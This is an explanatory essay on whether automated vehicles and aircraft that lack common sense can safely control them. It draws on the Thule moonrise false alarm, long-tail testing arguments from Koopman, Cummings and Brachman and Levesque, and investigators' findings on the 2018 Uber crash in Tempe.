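# Common sense and safety-critical control: can AI systems that lack it be trusted to drive and fly?

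## What is common sense, and what kind of control is at stake?

Safety-critical control is control of a machine that can injure or kill if it acts wrongly or fails to act. Computers have held part of that control in aircraft for decades, and they now drive cars on public roads, some with nobody behind the wheel. Most of these computers have lacked common sense, the ability to use ordinary knowledge of the world to act sensibly in a situation one has not prepared for. People disagreed about whether such machines need it before driverless cars existed. Some researchers hold that machines without it will keep failing in ways no person would, and should not have control until they have it. Many safety engineers reply that safety comes from margins, redundancy, monitoring and restricted operating conditions, none of which needs general intelligence.

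### The moon at Thule

In the autumn of 1960, the rising moon set off missile warnings at Thule in Greenland, the first station of the US Air Force's Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. The station had just entered service. Its four radars, each with a reflector about the size of a football field, scanned the sky over the Arctic, and computers rated the threat. Stone and Banner, in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, report that the warnings began at the lowest threat level, climbed rapidly to the highest and went automatically to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado.

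Stone and Banner date the alarm to 6 September. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Department of Defense by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives 5 October. The October date is more likely because the station was not working until 30 September.

A pulse radar calculates distance from the time between a pulse and its echo. For a missile at the edge of the system's range, about 4,800 km, that time is roughly three hundredths of a second. The moon is 384,400 km away, so its echo takes over two and a half seconds, by which time the radar has sent many more pulses. If the equipment times the moon's echo against one of those later pulses, the moon appears as a large object at missile range.

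No part had failed. As Wright (2015) points out in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, the radar correctly registered something big coming over the horizon where a Soviet attack would appear. According to Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, the people who specified the system's behaviour had not thought of the moon. They had considered other sources of false alarms. Ray, in the Air Defense Command study *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, summarises the requirement of November 1957, which called for a network that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray also describes a contributing cause. The tracking radar, whose duties included reducing the false-alarm rate, had been cut from the budget, and Thule did not have one until the middle of 1961.

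People caught the mistake. Before an alert could go to the president or the bombers, someone at the command centre had to confirm it by telephone with the radar site. In Stone and Banner's account, an Air Force captain at Thule suspected a malfunction and asked for time. He switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, noticed that the echoes stopped, and worked out that they came from the moon. According to Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, the people at the hurried conference that assessed the threat reasoned that the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Wainstein and colleagues note that the computers had also predicted no points of impact, and that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false.

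Retellings tend to make the incident more dramatic. Borning and Wright both repeat that the system reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, a figure missing from the official study's account, and Wright adds that the officers are calm in some versions while others describe a "sense of panic". *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* reports that the check took 15 to 20 minutes. If that is right, it used up all of the 15 minutes of warning that the radars were meant to provide. The official account is less dramatic and probably deserves more weight.

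RCA, the contractor, had proposed a test based on the lowest point of an object's orbit, which removed most of the false alarms caused by the moon. A member of a team from Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped to design the system, then realized that the radar could change its frequency about every two seconds, so that the moon's echo would return after the receiver had switched to another frequency. This stopped the alarms without giving the computer any more knowledge of the moon. The engineers made that knowledge unnecessary after an alarm showed them that something was missing.

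Smith's general lesson was that every program works on a model of the world, and a model has to leave things out to be useful. A mathematical proof that a program is "correct" shows that the program matches the model, but not that the model matches the world. He noted that traffic lights which detect waiting vehicles by their metal often miss bicycles, because they contain too little iron. He also once saw a tractor still halfway across a junction when the cross-traffic got its green light, because the timing suited faster vehicles. A design assumption is something that designers take to be always true of the world, the sensors or the people, and build the system on. At Thule, the designers assumed that anything large rising over that horizon would be a missile or one of the nuisances on the list.

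### Common sense and expertise

*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2022) defines common sense as the ability to use "ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" effectively to achieve ordinary, practical goals. In a talk summarised in the Institute for Experiential AI's *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (2024), Brachman adds that common sense is broadly known, obvious, simple and mostly about mundane things.

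Expertise is deep competence in a narrow domain, and AI has been far better at it than at common sense. Brachman and Levesque give Go, facial recognition and the diagnosis of infectious diseases as examples. Just outside its domain, an expert program tends to produce nonsense or nothing at all, a weakness known as brittleness. This hardly matters in chess, because the program deals only with the board, but the situations a driver can meet on a street have no such limit.

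Researchers have wanted to give programs common sense for nearly as long as the field of AI has existed. In his 1958 paper "Programs with Common Sense", John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, proposed writing knowledge down as sentences of formal logic and letting a program deduce what follows from them. In his example, a man is at his desk at home, his car is at home too, and he wants to be at the airport. From these facts, the program should derive that he must walk to the car and drive to the airport.

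In "Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense" (1984), McCarthy discussed expert systems, which were programs built on specialists' rules of thumb. His main example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections. MYCIN held facts about bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none about hospitals or death. McCarthy wrote that for a patient with cholera bacteria in the gut, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, which would presumably kill the bacteria, though the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. MYCIN could still be useful because a doctor decided whether to follow its advice. In safety-critical control, the program's output moves the machine directly.

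Brachman and Levesque think the research McCarthy started put too much weight on facts. Cyc, AI's longest-running project, has collected millions of everyday truths, such as that people need air to breathe, but it has not produced a robust system with common sense. They think the missing piece is machinery that retrieves the right fact at the right moment. Most of what people do all day is routine, including an uneventful drive to work, and they use common sense when something unusual interrupts the routine.

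In a review of Brachman and Levesque's book *Machines Like Us*, Kautz (2023) retells its example of a driver who stops at a red light on the way to a shop and finds it still red after five minutes. The signal may have failed, in which case the sensible thing is to turn round and cross at another junction. If the driver can hear a marching band and it is the Fourth of July, a parade has probably closed the street, and the driver should go around it or pick a different shop. Kautz finds the example thought-provoking but the book's algorithms inadequate for it. He objects that any surprise has an unlimited number of possible explanations, so a machine needs probabilities, rather than fixed rules about what is typical, to choose among them.

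### How the machines drive and fly

An automated driving system is hardware and software that together do the whole driving task within set conditions, with no human driver watching. A common design divides the work into five steps, which the system repeats many times a second. Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead of the car, and a delivery van is stopped in her path.

1. *Sensing.* Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, deliver raw data. The car also works out its own position, usually with the help of a detailed map.
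2. *Recognising.* Software turns the data into a list of objects: one cyclist, 20 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres a second; one van, stationary.
3. *Predicting.* The system attaches likely movements to each object, say an 80 percent chance that the cyclist swings out around the van and a 20 percent chance that she stops behind it.
4. *Planning.* The system compares possible paths for the car, discards those that come too close to a predicted position, and scores the rest for safety, legality, progress and comfort.
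5. *Acting.* A controller converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Engineers train a neural network to do the recognition step rather than writing its rules by hand. They train it on many labelled examples until its outputs match the labels. Prediction is now largely trained in the same way. Planning long consisted of hand-written rules and scoring formulas, but developers increasingly train that step too, and some train a single network that maps camera images more or less directly to a path. The acting step is still mostly conventional control engineering.

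The design assumptions in a hand-written planner are in its code, where a reviewer can in principle find them. A trained network's assumptions lie in the choice of training examples, and people may not discover them until a car meets a scene unlike any of those examples.

An autopilot is a much simpler thing. To hold an altitude it can use a formula of this kind:

elevator command = *a* × (target altitude − measured altitude) − *b* × measured rate of climb

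Engineers choose the constants *a* and *b* from the known physics of the aircraft. When the aircraft is too low, the formula produces a nose-up command, and the climb-rate term keeps the aircraft from overshooting. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. These computers use a larger set of formulas, called a flight-control law, to turn the pilot's inputs and the sensor readings into movements of the surfaces. The law may also block commands that would take the aircraft past a safe limit.

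The altitude-control formula does not recognise objects. Its inputs are a small set of numbers, and pilots and air traffic controllers deal with the rest of the world. This makes its mathematics far easier to check than a neural network. But the formula uses the measured altitude, so it works only if that measurement is correct. Designers use duplicate sensors and cross-checks to catch false values. If one gets past them, the formula itself includes no wider information about the flight that could expose the error.

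### Who supervises, and where

Many cars on sale steer and brake for long stretches but have only driver assistance, not automation in the sense above. A human driver must supervise and remains responsible, supplying the common sense as the doctor did with MYCIN. The engineering standards body SAE International defines a widely used scale of driving automation in its standard J3016. At Level 0 the human does the driving. Level 1 helps with steering or speed, and Level 2 helps with both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving within the conditions it is designed for. A Level 3 car may require a person in the driver's seat to take over, a Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, must manage without one, and a Level 5 car would drive wherever a person could.

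A system's operating conditions (its "operational design domain" in the standards) are the roads, weather, speeds and hours its designers built it for. A taxi company may confine its cars to the mapped streets of one city and keep them in the depot when it snows. These limits remove much of the difficulty, but a mattress or a funeral procession can still turn up on a sunny, mapped street.

Such events make up the long tail, the very large number of situations that are each rare but together come up regularly. As a made-up example, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once every 100 million miles on average. Most drivers will never see any particular kind. But a car will meet some odd situation every 10,000 miles on average, and a fleet that drives a million miles a week will meet about a hundred a week.

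When an automated vehicle cannot continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. It may also call on remote assistance, people in an operations centre who respond to its requests for guidance without steering it. Both depend on the software detecting that something is wrong, and the design also assumes that a stopped car does no harm where it stands. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the nearest equivalent is to hand control back to the pilots at whatever moment the automation disconnects.

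### Telling a lack of common sense from a fault

After an accident it is easy to blame any machine for lacking common sense, and without a stricter test the phrase explains very little. A failure counts as one of common sense if it meets three conditions:

- The needed information was available to the system, through its sensors, its maps or its memory.
- An ordinary person would have known what to do with that information.
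- The missing knowledge lay outside the task as people had programmed the system or trained it.

Hitting a pedestrian whom fog hid from every sensor does not show a lack of common sense, because the system never received the information. Neither does mishandling an emergency that only a test pilot could have understood. A network that overlooks one ordinary pedestrian in many thousands doesn't count either, because it is doing the task it was trained for, though imperfectly, and better training may lower its error rate.

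Unlike the false alarm at Thule, the one on 3 June 1980 came from a broken part. Displays at the Strategic Air Command showed Soviet missiles on their way, and about a hundred B-52 crews were ordered to start their engines. Borning attributes the alarm to a failed chip in a computer that relayed messages between command posts. The computer constantly sent filler messages to test the lines, with a zero in the field for missiles detected, and the faulty chip put random digits there. Replacing the chip, whose price the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) puts at 46 cents, gets rid of the false digits.

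A coding error is a mismatch between a program and what its designers asked for. If a programmer at Thule had mistyped a threshold, so that one meteor set off the highest threat level, a colleague could have found the error by comparing the code with the requirement, which mentioned meteors. Proofs of correctness are meant to catch such mistakes. Comparing the code with the requirement would not have revealed the problem with the moon, because the requirement didn't mention it.

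Thule passes the test, though the system arguably had only half the information it needed. It had the direction of the echo and the awkward fact that it predicted no points of impact, but it had no table of moonrises.

A failure can also have more than one cause. For example, a sensor may break, and the automation may then act on a reading that any person would have recognised as impossible. The broken sensor explains the false reading, and the three conditions apply to what the automation did next. Even the 1980 alert was partly like this. The messages carried none of the standard error checks, and the command posts' displays contradicted one another. Officers who noticed the contradiction called off the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds.

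Some failures cannot be classified because too little is known about them. In November 1979, data from a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. Borning attributes this to an operator's mistake, but according to the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be replicated. The same problem arises with a car crash when the manufacturer does not disclose what the software registered beforehand.

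The ordinary-person condition is the hardest to apply consistently. Brachman told the Institute for Experiential AI that he expects most people to share a core of common sense, but that the details differ between cultures, and that NASA engineers probably have their own second nature that outsiders lack. Pilots surely do too. Few passengers could recover a stalling airliner, so the fair question in the cockpit is whether a layperson, told in plain words what the instruments showed, would have seen that it could not be true. Because hindsight makes a yes more likely, the common-sense label should apply only when the knowledge looks obvious to someone who has not heard how the flight or drive ended.

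## Why would a controller without common sense be expected to fail?

People who want to stop such machines from driving or flying on their own usually argue from three premises to a conclusion:

1. The world produces situations that no designer foresaw and no set of training examples contains.
2. In such a situation, a controller that only applies rules or learned patterns has nothing to fall back on.
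3. When the controller is driving a car or flying an aircraft, some of those situations are dangerous.
4. So nobody should give such a controller unsupervised control.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because every controller, human drivers included, will meet some dangerous situations it cannot handle. The argument also needs the claim that these situations come up often enough, and end badly enough, to outweigh whatever the machine does better than a person. People who make the argument differ over how much of that claim they would defend.

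### Who makes the argument

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early version of this argument about computers in general in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that no set of rules can capture people's everyday know-how.

Brachman and Levesque apply the idea to autonomous machines with a driverless version of their stuck traffic light example. In the publisher's summary of *Machines Like Us*, an owner sends a self-driving car to collect the groceries. The car drives better than its owner, but when it reaches a light stuck on red, it waits there indefinitely. Its lane-following, obstacle avoidance and route calculation all work, but they don't help it with this problem. A programmer could add a rule that any light still red after five minutes is broken. That rule would usually get the car to the shop, but on the Fourth of July it would also make the car try to cross a parade.

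Brachman and Levesque conclude that no system that "purports to be autonomous" should go into service without common sense. They also want such systems to have reasons for what they do and to accept advice. In an interview for TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, Levesque said that the right principles have to guide a system's behaviour, and that reciting them on request is not enough. If a car could accept advice, a passenger could tell it the light is broken and it would change its plan without an engineer retraining it.

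The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks in the title of an *Aeon* essay, "How do you teach a car that a snowman won't walk across the road?" (also published as *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can*). Recognition software might well class a snowman at the kerb as a pedestrian because the shape is similar, and the prediction software would then give it some chance of stepping out. A child knows that snowmen can't walk, and the essay describes this as core knowledge, most of it tacit. People also know, for instance, that a flock of birds on the road will probably fly off as the car approaches and that a pile of broken glass won't. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) uses the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota's phrase "barrier of meaning" for the gap between people, who understand the situations they meet, and machines, which do not yet.

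Dixon (2019), in *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…*, criticises Mitchell for hoping that machines could learn common sense roughly as children do, because children have minds to train and AI "has only circuits". If Dixon is right, the argument for expecting failure holds for every future machine, whereas on Mitchell's view research could one day make it obsolete.

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), Missy Cummings, an engineer who later advised the US highway safety agency, NHTSA, distinguishes two kinds of reasoning that people use to perceive the world. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture from what the senses detect, and top-down reasoning uses expectations to fill in what they miss. When snow covers part of a lane marking, for example, a driver sees the exposed pieces of line and infers where the rest must run. Cummings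 thinks that machine learning does only the bottom-up part, which makes it brittle. That brittleness is a nuisance when a phone menu can't follow an Appalachian accent, but it can kill someone when software is steering a vehicle.

She ranks driving tasks by their uncertainty, and the need for top-down reasoning grows at each step. Keeping to a lane is a skill, and computers do it well as long as their sensors are reliable. Stopping at a stop sign means choosing the right stored rule. Recognising a stop sign half hidden by a bush takes knowledge, and sorting out several contradictory signs takes expertise.

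Her most convincing example is a crash between a driverless shuttle and a tractor-trailer. The truck's driver was backing up very slowly to get more room and expected the vehicle behind him to back up too, as drivers do. The shuttle had no rule for that. It also could not drive in reverse, so it could not have backed out of the way even if it had understood the situation. A person in its place might still have stopped further back or sounded the horn.

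Cummings draws a much milder conclusion than Brachman and Levesque do. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, which she wrote for IEEE Spectrum after her time at NHTSA, she calls it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause. She wants regulators to set operating boundaries and issue permits.

### How many surprises are there?

People disagree about how many kinds of odd event happen on roads. If there are only a few, developers can encounter each kind once and fix how the car handles it. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, has shown how much depends on the number of kinds.

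Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines two worlds. In both, a car at first meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, and the car meets each kind once every 100 million miles on average. The other has 100,000 kinds, and the car meets each once every 100 billion miles on average. In both worlds, developers fix each kind perfectly the first time a car meets it.

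If a car meets a certain kind once every *M* miles on average, its chance of getting through any single mile without meeting that kind is 1 − 1/*M*. To get through *t* miles it has to succeed every time, so the chances multiply:

chance of not having met the kind after *t* miles = (1 − 1/*M*)^*t* ≈ e^(−*t*/*M*)

Only the kinds that no car has met can still cause a surprise, so the same expression gives the share of the original surprise rate that remains.

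Koopman calculated his example for a billion miles of testing. The driverless-taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. For 271 million miles, the formula gives about 0.07 (e^(−2.71)) for the world with 100 kinds and about 0.997 (e^(−0.00271)) for the world with 100,000.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average miles between meetings with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
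| Kinds fixed after 271 million miles | about 93 | about 271 |
| Share of the original surprise rate remaining | about 7% | about 99.7% |
| Average miles to the next surprise | about 15 million | about 1 million |
| Miles needed to halve the surprise rate | 69 million | 69 billion |

With 100,000 kinds of surprise, the developers would fix more problems but make surprises only slightly rarer. Over Koopman's billion miles, they would find and fix 1 percent of the kinds, which would lengthen the gap between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

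Nobody knows which of these worlds driving resembles, and early experience cannot settle it, because over the first 10 million miles developers should expect about 9.5 surprises in one world and 10 in the other. Real roads presumably have a mixture of common and rare kinds of surprise. The common ones turn up first, so the surprise rate falls quickly at first and then levels off, and anyone who extrapolates from early progress will be too optimistic. This leveling off is the ceiling in the title of Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), where he warns that driving, failing and fixing may never make a vehicle acceptably safe.

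The best reason to expect many unusual situations is that ordinary things can combine in so many ways. A contributor to the online discussion *What's Hard About Long Tails?* points out that a space with many dimensions has exponentially many corners. Twenty yes-or-no features of a street scene, for example, allow more than a million combinations.

Most combinations of familiar things make no difference to how a car should drive, but some do. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include the detail that distinguishes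 these two scenes.

Shwartz (2021), in The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?*, suggests that there might be 1.4 billion edge cases, because there are 1.4 billion drivers and each has at least one strange story. This is a poor estimate, since many of those stories must describe similar events, such as meeting a deer on the road. He argues more convincingly that the number of surprises depends on operating conditions. A shuttle that runs along a single street at 5 miles an hour will meet few surprises and can do little damage when it meets one. A city taxi will meet more, and a car that may go anywhere will meet the most. The premise that a controller will meet unforeseen situations is therefore weak for a campus shuttle and gets stronger as the operating conditions widen.

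The assumption of perfect fixes is also wrong, because a repair can do less or more than assumed. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that a repair can introduce a new fault. Koopman adds in his 2026 essay that retraining a network on a problem case sometimes fails to fix even that case. But one repair may also fix many kinds of problem at once. A car that has learned to avoid one flooded street may avoid others.

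The number of kinds therefore depends both on the road and on how widely the controller generalises, which is why common sense matters here. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He might have driven between them, but something looked wrong and he slowed down. The dog was up on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin for him to see. He had no special rule about dogs on leashes, but the habit of slowing down when something looks odd covers a very large number of kinds. A driver who has that habit is in a situation much closer to the world with 100 kinds.

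### Does the machine have nothing to fall back on?

A controller without common sense can still respond to situations it was not trained on. A trained network produces some output for any input, and that output may be reasonable if the new scene is close to those in its training. Koopman gives the example of a network trained on dry days and wet days. A damp road after rain lies between the two, and the network may treat it as either. Ice or a flood lies far outside both, so the training provides no basis for a response. Engineers also build in fallbacks, such as stopping or calling remote assistance.

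Those fallbacks work only if the system detects that it needs them, and Koopman writes that machine learning tends to be over-confident in exactly the cases it was not trained on. A car that assigns a high confidence score to a wrong answer keeps driving instead of requesting help. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that such models cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough. A more defensible premise would be that a controller built on learned patterns cannot reliably detect when a situation falls outside them. This is an engineering problem, and solving it might take much less than common sense, because a statistical alarm can flag unfamiliar input without explaining it. Koopman says that people are working on such alarms but that the problem is far from solved.

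Some of the usual evidence that AI systems lack common sense shows brittleness instead. Cummings cites experiments in which four stickers on a stop sign made a vision program read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit, and others in which changing a single pixel made a program mislabel an object. These programs failed at the task they were trained to do. Cummings doubts that better training can reduce such failures enough. She compares gathering more examples for each gap to plugging a dyke with a finger, since every new sensor or condition requires more data.

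Her broader claim is that machine learning "fundamentally" lacks top-down reasoning. She made it in 2021, before developers began equipping vehicles with vision-language models, which can describe and reason about a scene in words, so the claim now needs testing against those models. Even Brachman and Levesque told TechTarget that they were cautiously excited by progress in language models, although Levesque complained that nobody understands how the models arrive at their answers.

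### People fail in strange situations too

Common sense does not make people safe drivers. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that improperly passed a stopped school bus with its red lights on and stop signs out in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. Three cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Brachman himself says common sense "only takes you so far". He points out that if it were enough, subway stations would not need signs telling people not to climb down after things they have dropped on the track.

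The argument requires only that human drivers do better than a controller without common sense in unforeseen situations, and Koopman thinks they do. People who meet something new slow down, give themselves time and "muddle through". The overall safety record supports this indirectly. Koopman (2023) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, have about one fatality per 100 million miles. If odd situations are as common as the argument requires, people must be getting through nearly all of them without killing anyone.

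The objection does more to weaken the conclusion. Even if a machine without common sense handles new situations worse than people do, that alone does not show that it is more dangerous overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over a certain distance human drivers cause ten serious crashes through inattention and one by mishandling something new, while a machine causes one ordinary crash and four in new situations. The machine is four times worse in new situations, but it has five crashes in total to the humans' eleven. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, and if that comparison is sound, something like this may already be happening.

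### Strange failures and harmful ones

Failures that make people laugh or shudder are often harmless. In a column for *Science*, Mitchell describes a Tesla that kept braking abruptly at one spot for no apparent reason. Its owner eventually noticed a billboard there showing a sheriff holding up a stop sign. No person would make that mistake, but on an empty road it only delays the car by a few seconds. The car at the stuck light hurts nobody either, and a car that slows down for a snowman is making the safer mistake.

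How much harm a mistake does depends on what is nearby. Abrupt braking on a busy road, for example, risks a collision from behind. According to Cummings, NHTSA told Tesla in May 2022 that it had received 758 complaints about two Tesla models braking for no reason. These were complaints, not crashes, so they show that the behaviour was common but not how dangerous it was. Koopman argues that an event that could have been severe is a safety problem even if nobody got hurt, because "getting lucky doesn't scale". That seems right, provided that someone estimates how likely the severe outcome was rather than judging by how foolish the machine looked.

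A harder problem is that the rarest failures may be the worst. In *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), a book extract in Nautilus, Levesque asks the reader to estimate the average of a trillion numbers by sampling them. Most of the numbers are tiny, but about one in a thousand is around a million, one in a million is around 10 billion, and one in a billion is around 100 trillion. After a thousand samples, the average seems to be about 1,000. After a billion, it has settled at about 10,000 and looks trustworthy. The true average is 100,000. If each number stood for a year's deaths with some new technology in use, the estimate of 10,000 would be far below the roughly 36,000 people who died in US traffic in 2012, but the true average would be almost three times that toll.

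Levesque's example is extreme, as he says. In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, someone responds to a similar example about an insurance company by objecting that a tail has to end somewhere, because the insurer cannot pay out more than the value of everything it covers. The harm from a car crash is also limited, since it can only kill the people in and around the vehicles. So for a single car, rare failures cannot keep raising the average as they do in Levesque's collection.

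Every car in a fleet runs the same software. Koopman, Kane and Black list events that could therefore make many vehicles fail at once: a clock change, a flood, a street full of Halloween costumes, or a coordinated attack on a security flaw. They compare such an event to a "zero-day" attack in computer security, in which the damage spreads before anyone can write a fix. Human drivers, by contrast, make mistakes more or less independently of one another. The argument from rare disasters is therefore stronger against a large fleet than against any one car in it.

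### Is it enough to stop?

A controller does not need to understand a situation if it can respond safely when it does not understand. A slow vehicle on a quiet street can usually do this by stopping, which probably answers the argument in the case of Shwartz's campus shuttle.

On busier streets, whether stopping is safe depends on where and when the car stops. Cummings describes a crash in June 2022 in which a driverless taxi from the company Cruise began a left turn across oncoming traffic, having chosen a workable path. Halfway through, its software predicted that an oncoming Prius was about to turn, which was physically impossible at the Prius's speed. The taxi braked hard and stopped in the middle of the intersection, where the Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars. The taxi would apparently have got across if it had kept going.

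A stopped car can also endanger people who have nothing to do with it. Koopman told the House committee that driverless taxis had stopped where they blocked emergency vehicles. Many cars may also stop at once. Cummings mentions a cluster of 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their operations centre, and Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, reports that hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled during a power cut in San Francisco.

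Choosing a good place to stop takes ordinary knowledge, such as knowing that fire engines need room to get through and that nobody should park on a railway crossing. Engineers can write down much of this in advance, because there are far fewer bad places to stop than reasons for stopping. Stopping therefore makes the problem much smaller for road vehicles, but not for aircraft.

### A label for use after the crash

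A sceptic could object that, even with the three conditions for a failure of common sense, people apply the label only after a machine has done something silly. Brachman and Levesque are open to this objection because they list an exact technical definition of common sense, and tests for its presence, among the questions researchers have yet to answer.

Koopman's definition of "edge case" has a similar problem. In his 2026 essay, he defines edge cases as things that the training data underrepresents, and adds that a vehicle which makes a mistake without an equipment defect has "by definition" met one. No evidence could then show that such a mistake had another cause, so the definition cannot support a prediction. It is still useful to engineers because it stops a company from excusing a failure by calling the situation rare.

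Researchers could avoid this problem by deciding what counts as the right response before the drive. They could write down a set of unusual scenes, ask ordinary people what a driver should do in each, and then test the software on scenes its developers have never seen. Raichelgauz makes a similar proposal in *Autonomous cars need common sense*. He wants the industry to measure common sense continuously during routine driving, for example by checking whether a car allows for pedestrians hidden behind a parked truck. He runs a company that develops driving software, so he has an interest in the industry adopting a new measure, but the idea is still sound because it doesn't require waiting for a crash.

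Such a test would measure only behaviour. A car could slow down beside parked trucks because it had seen many of them, without knowing what a truck can hide. This hardly matters for safety-critical control, as long as the sensible behaviour carries over to new scenes. The argument is better without any claim about what real understanding is.

### What would count against the argument

If the argument is right, a driverless fleet should keep encountering new kinds of harmful situations at a fairly steady rate per mile, however many its developers have already fixed. The rate should rise when the fleet moves to a city with different weather and habits. If new kinds of failure instead became steadily rarer and stayed rare after a move, that would be strong evidence against the argument. At 271 million miles, the rate of new surprises differs about fifteenfold between Koopman's two worlds, which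 is a large enough gap to detect with a careful log. The company would have to define a "kind" in advance. It would also have to count every case that remote staff resolved, because Koopman regards today's driverless taxis as hybrids of computer and human driver, and a good record for the hybrid is little evidence about the computer alone.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?* responds to a sceptic who points out that the big technology companies build extremely complex software by releasing it with faults and fixing them as they appear. The paper replies that such software is still full of bugs and does not need to be highly reliable. A log of the kind described above would show whether the same method can produce software that does need to be highly reliable.

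The conclusion could also be wrong even if the premises are true. A driverless fleet might keep failing in new and peculiar ways but still kill and injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, over enough miles to include the rare events that affect many cars at once. Brachman and Levesque's demand that no autonomous system go into service without common sense would then be very hard to defend. Cummings's call for permits and operating boundaries would still be justified, since regulators would need both to know that the fleet's safety record was real.

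## What did investigators find after the serious automated-driving crashes?

If a lack of common sense makes automated driving dangerous, crash investigations should include cases that meet the three conditions: the system had the information, an ordinary person would have known what to do with it, and the missing knowledge lay outside the task its developers had set. Investigators have published enough about an Uber test car, a Cruise taxi and a series of Teslas to check. A more mundane problem, such as a missing safety margin, a careless test programme or an inattentive supervisor, also explains much of what happened in each case.

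### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide, lit avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government and can recommend changes but not impose them.

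Uber's software predicted an object's path from its recent track and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle's goal, for instance, was to continue along its lane. The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its track and started a new one.

| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
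|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
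| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it lost the information that she was moving sideways across the road. When it kept one class long enough to build a new track, it used the goal assigned to that class and predicted that she would travel up the left lane instead of across it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far for that plan to work.

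The software never classed her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her a goal, because it gave goals only to pedestrians near a crossing. According to the NTSB's more detailed description, the software might still have used a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it had kept classing them as a pedestrian. The NTSB's statement that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians is therefore slightly overstated.

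Uber's system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had limited the car's automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a crash required exceeding either limit, the software paused while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the pause began. If the crash was still unavoidable within the limits when the pause ended, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

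By a rough estimate from the NTSB's figures, a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have prevented the crash. The software first classed Herzberg as a bicycle at that point, when the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 within Uber's braking limits. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 40 to stop within those limits. At the harder braking that Tempe police calculated for that road, it would have needed about 21 metres, plus the distance it covered before the brakes took hold. Full braking at that point would probably have made the impact, which happened at 39 mph, much slower.

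The Tempe crash clearly meets the first two conditions. The sensors repeatedly located Herzberg for more than five seconds, and any adult knows that something halfway across a road will probably keep crossing, whatever it is.

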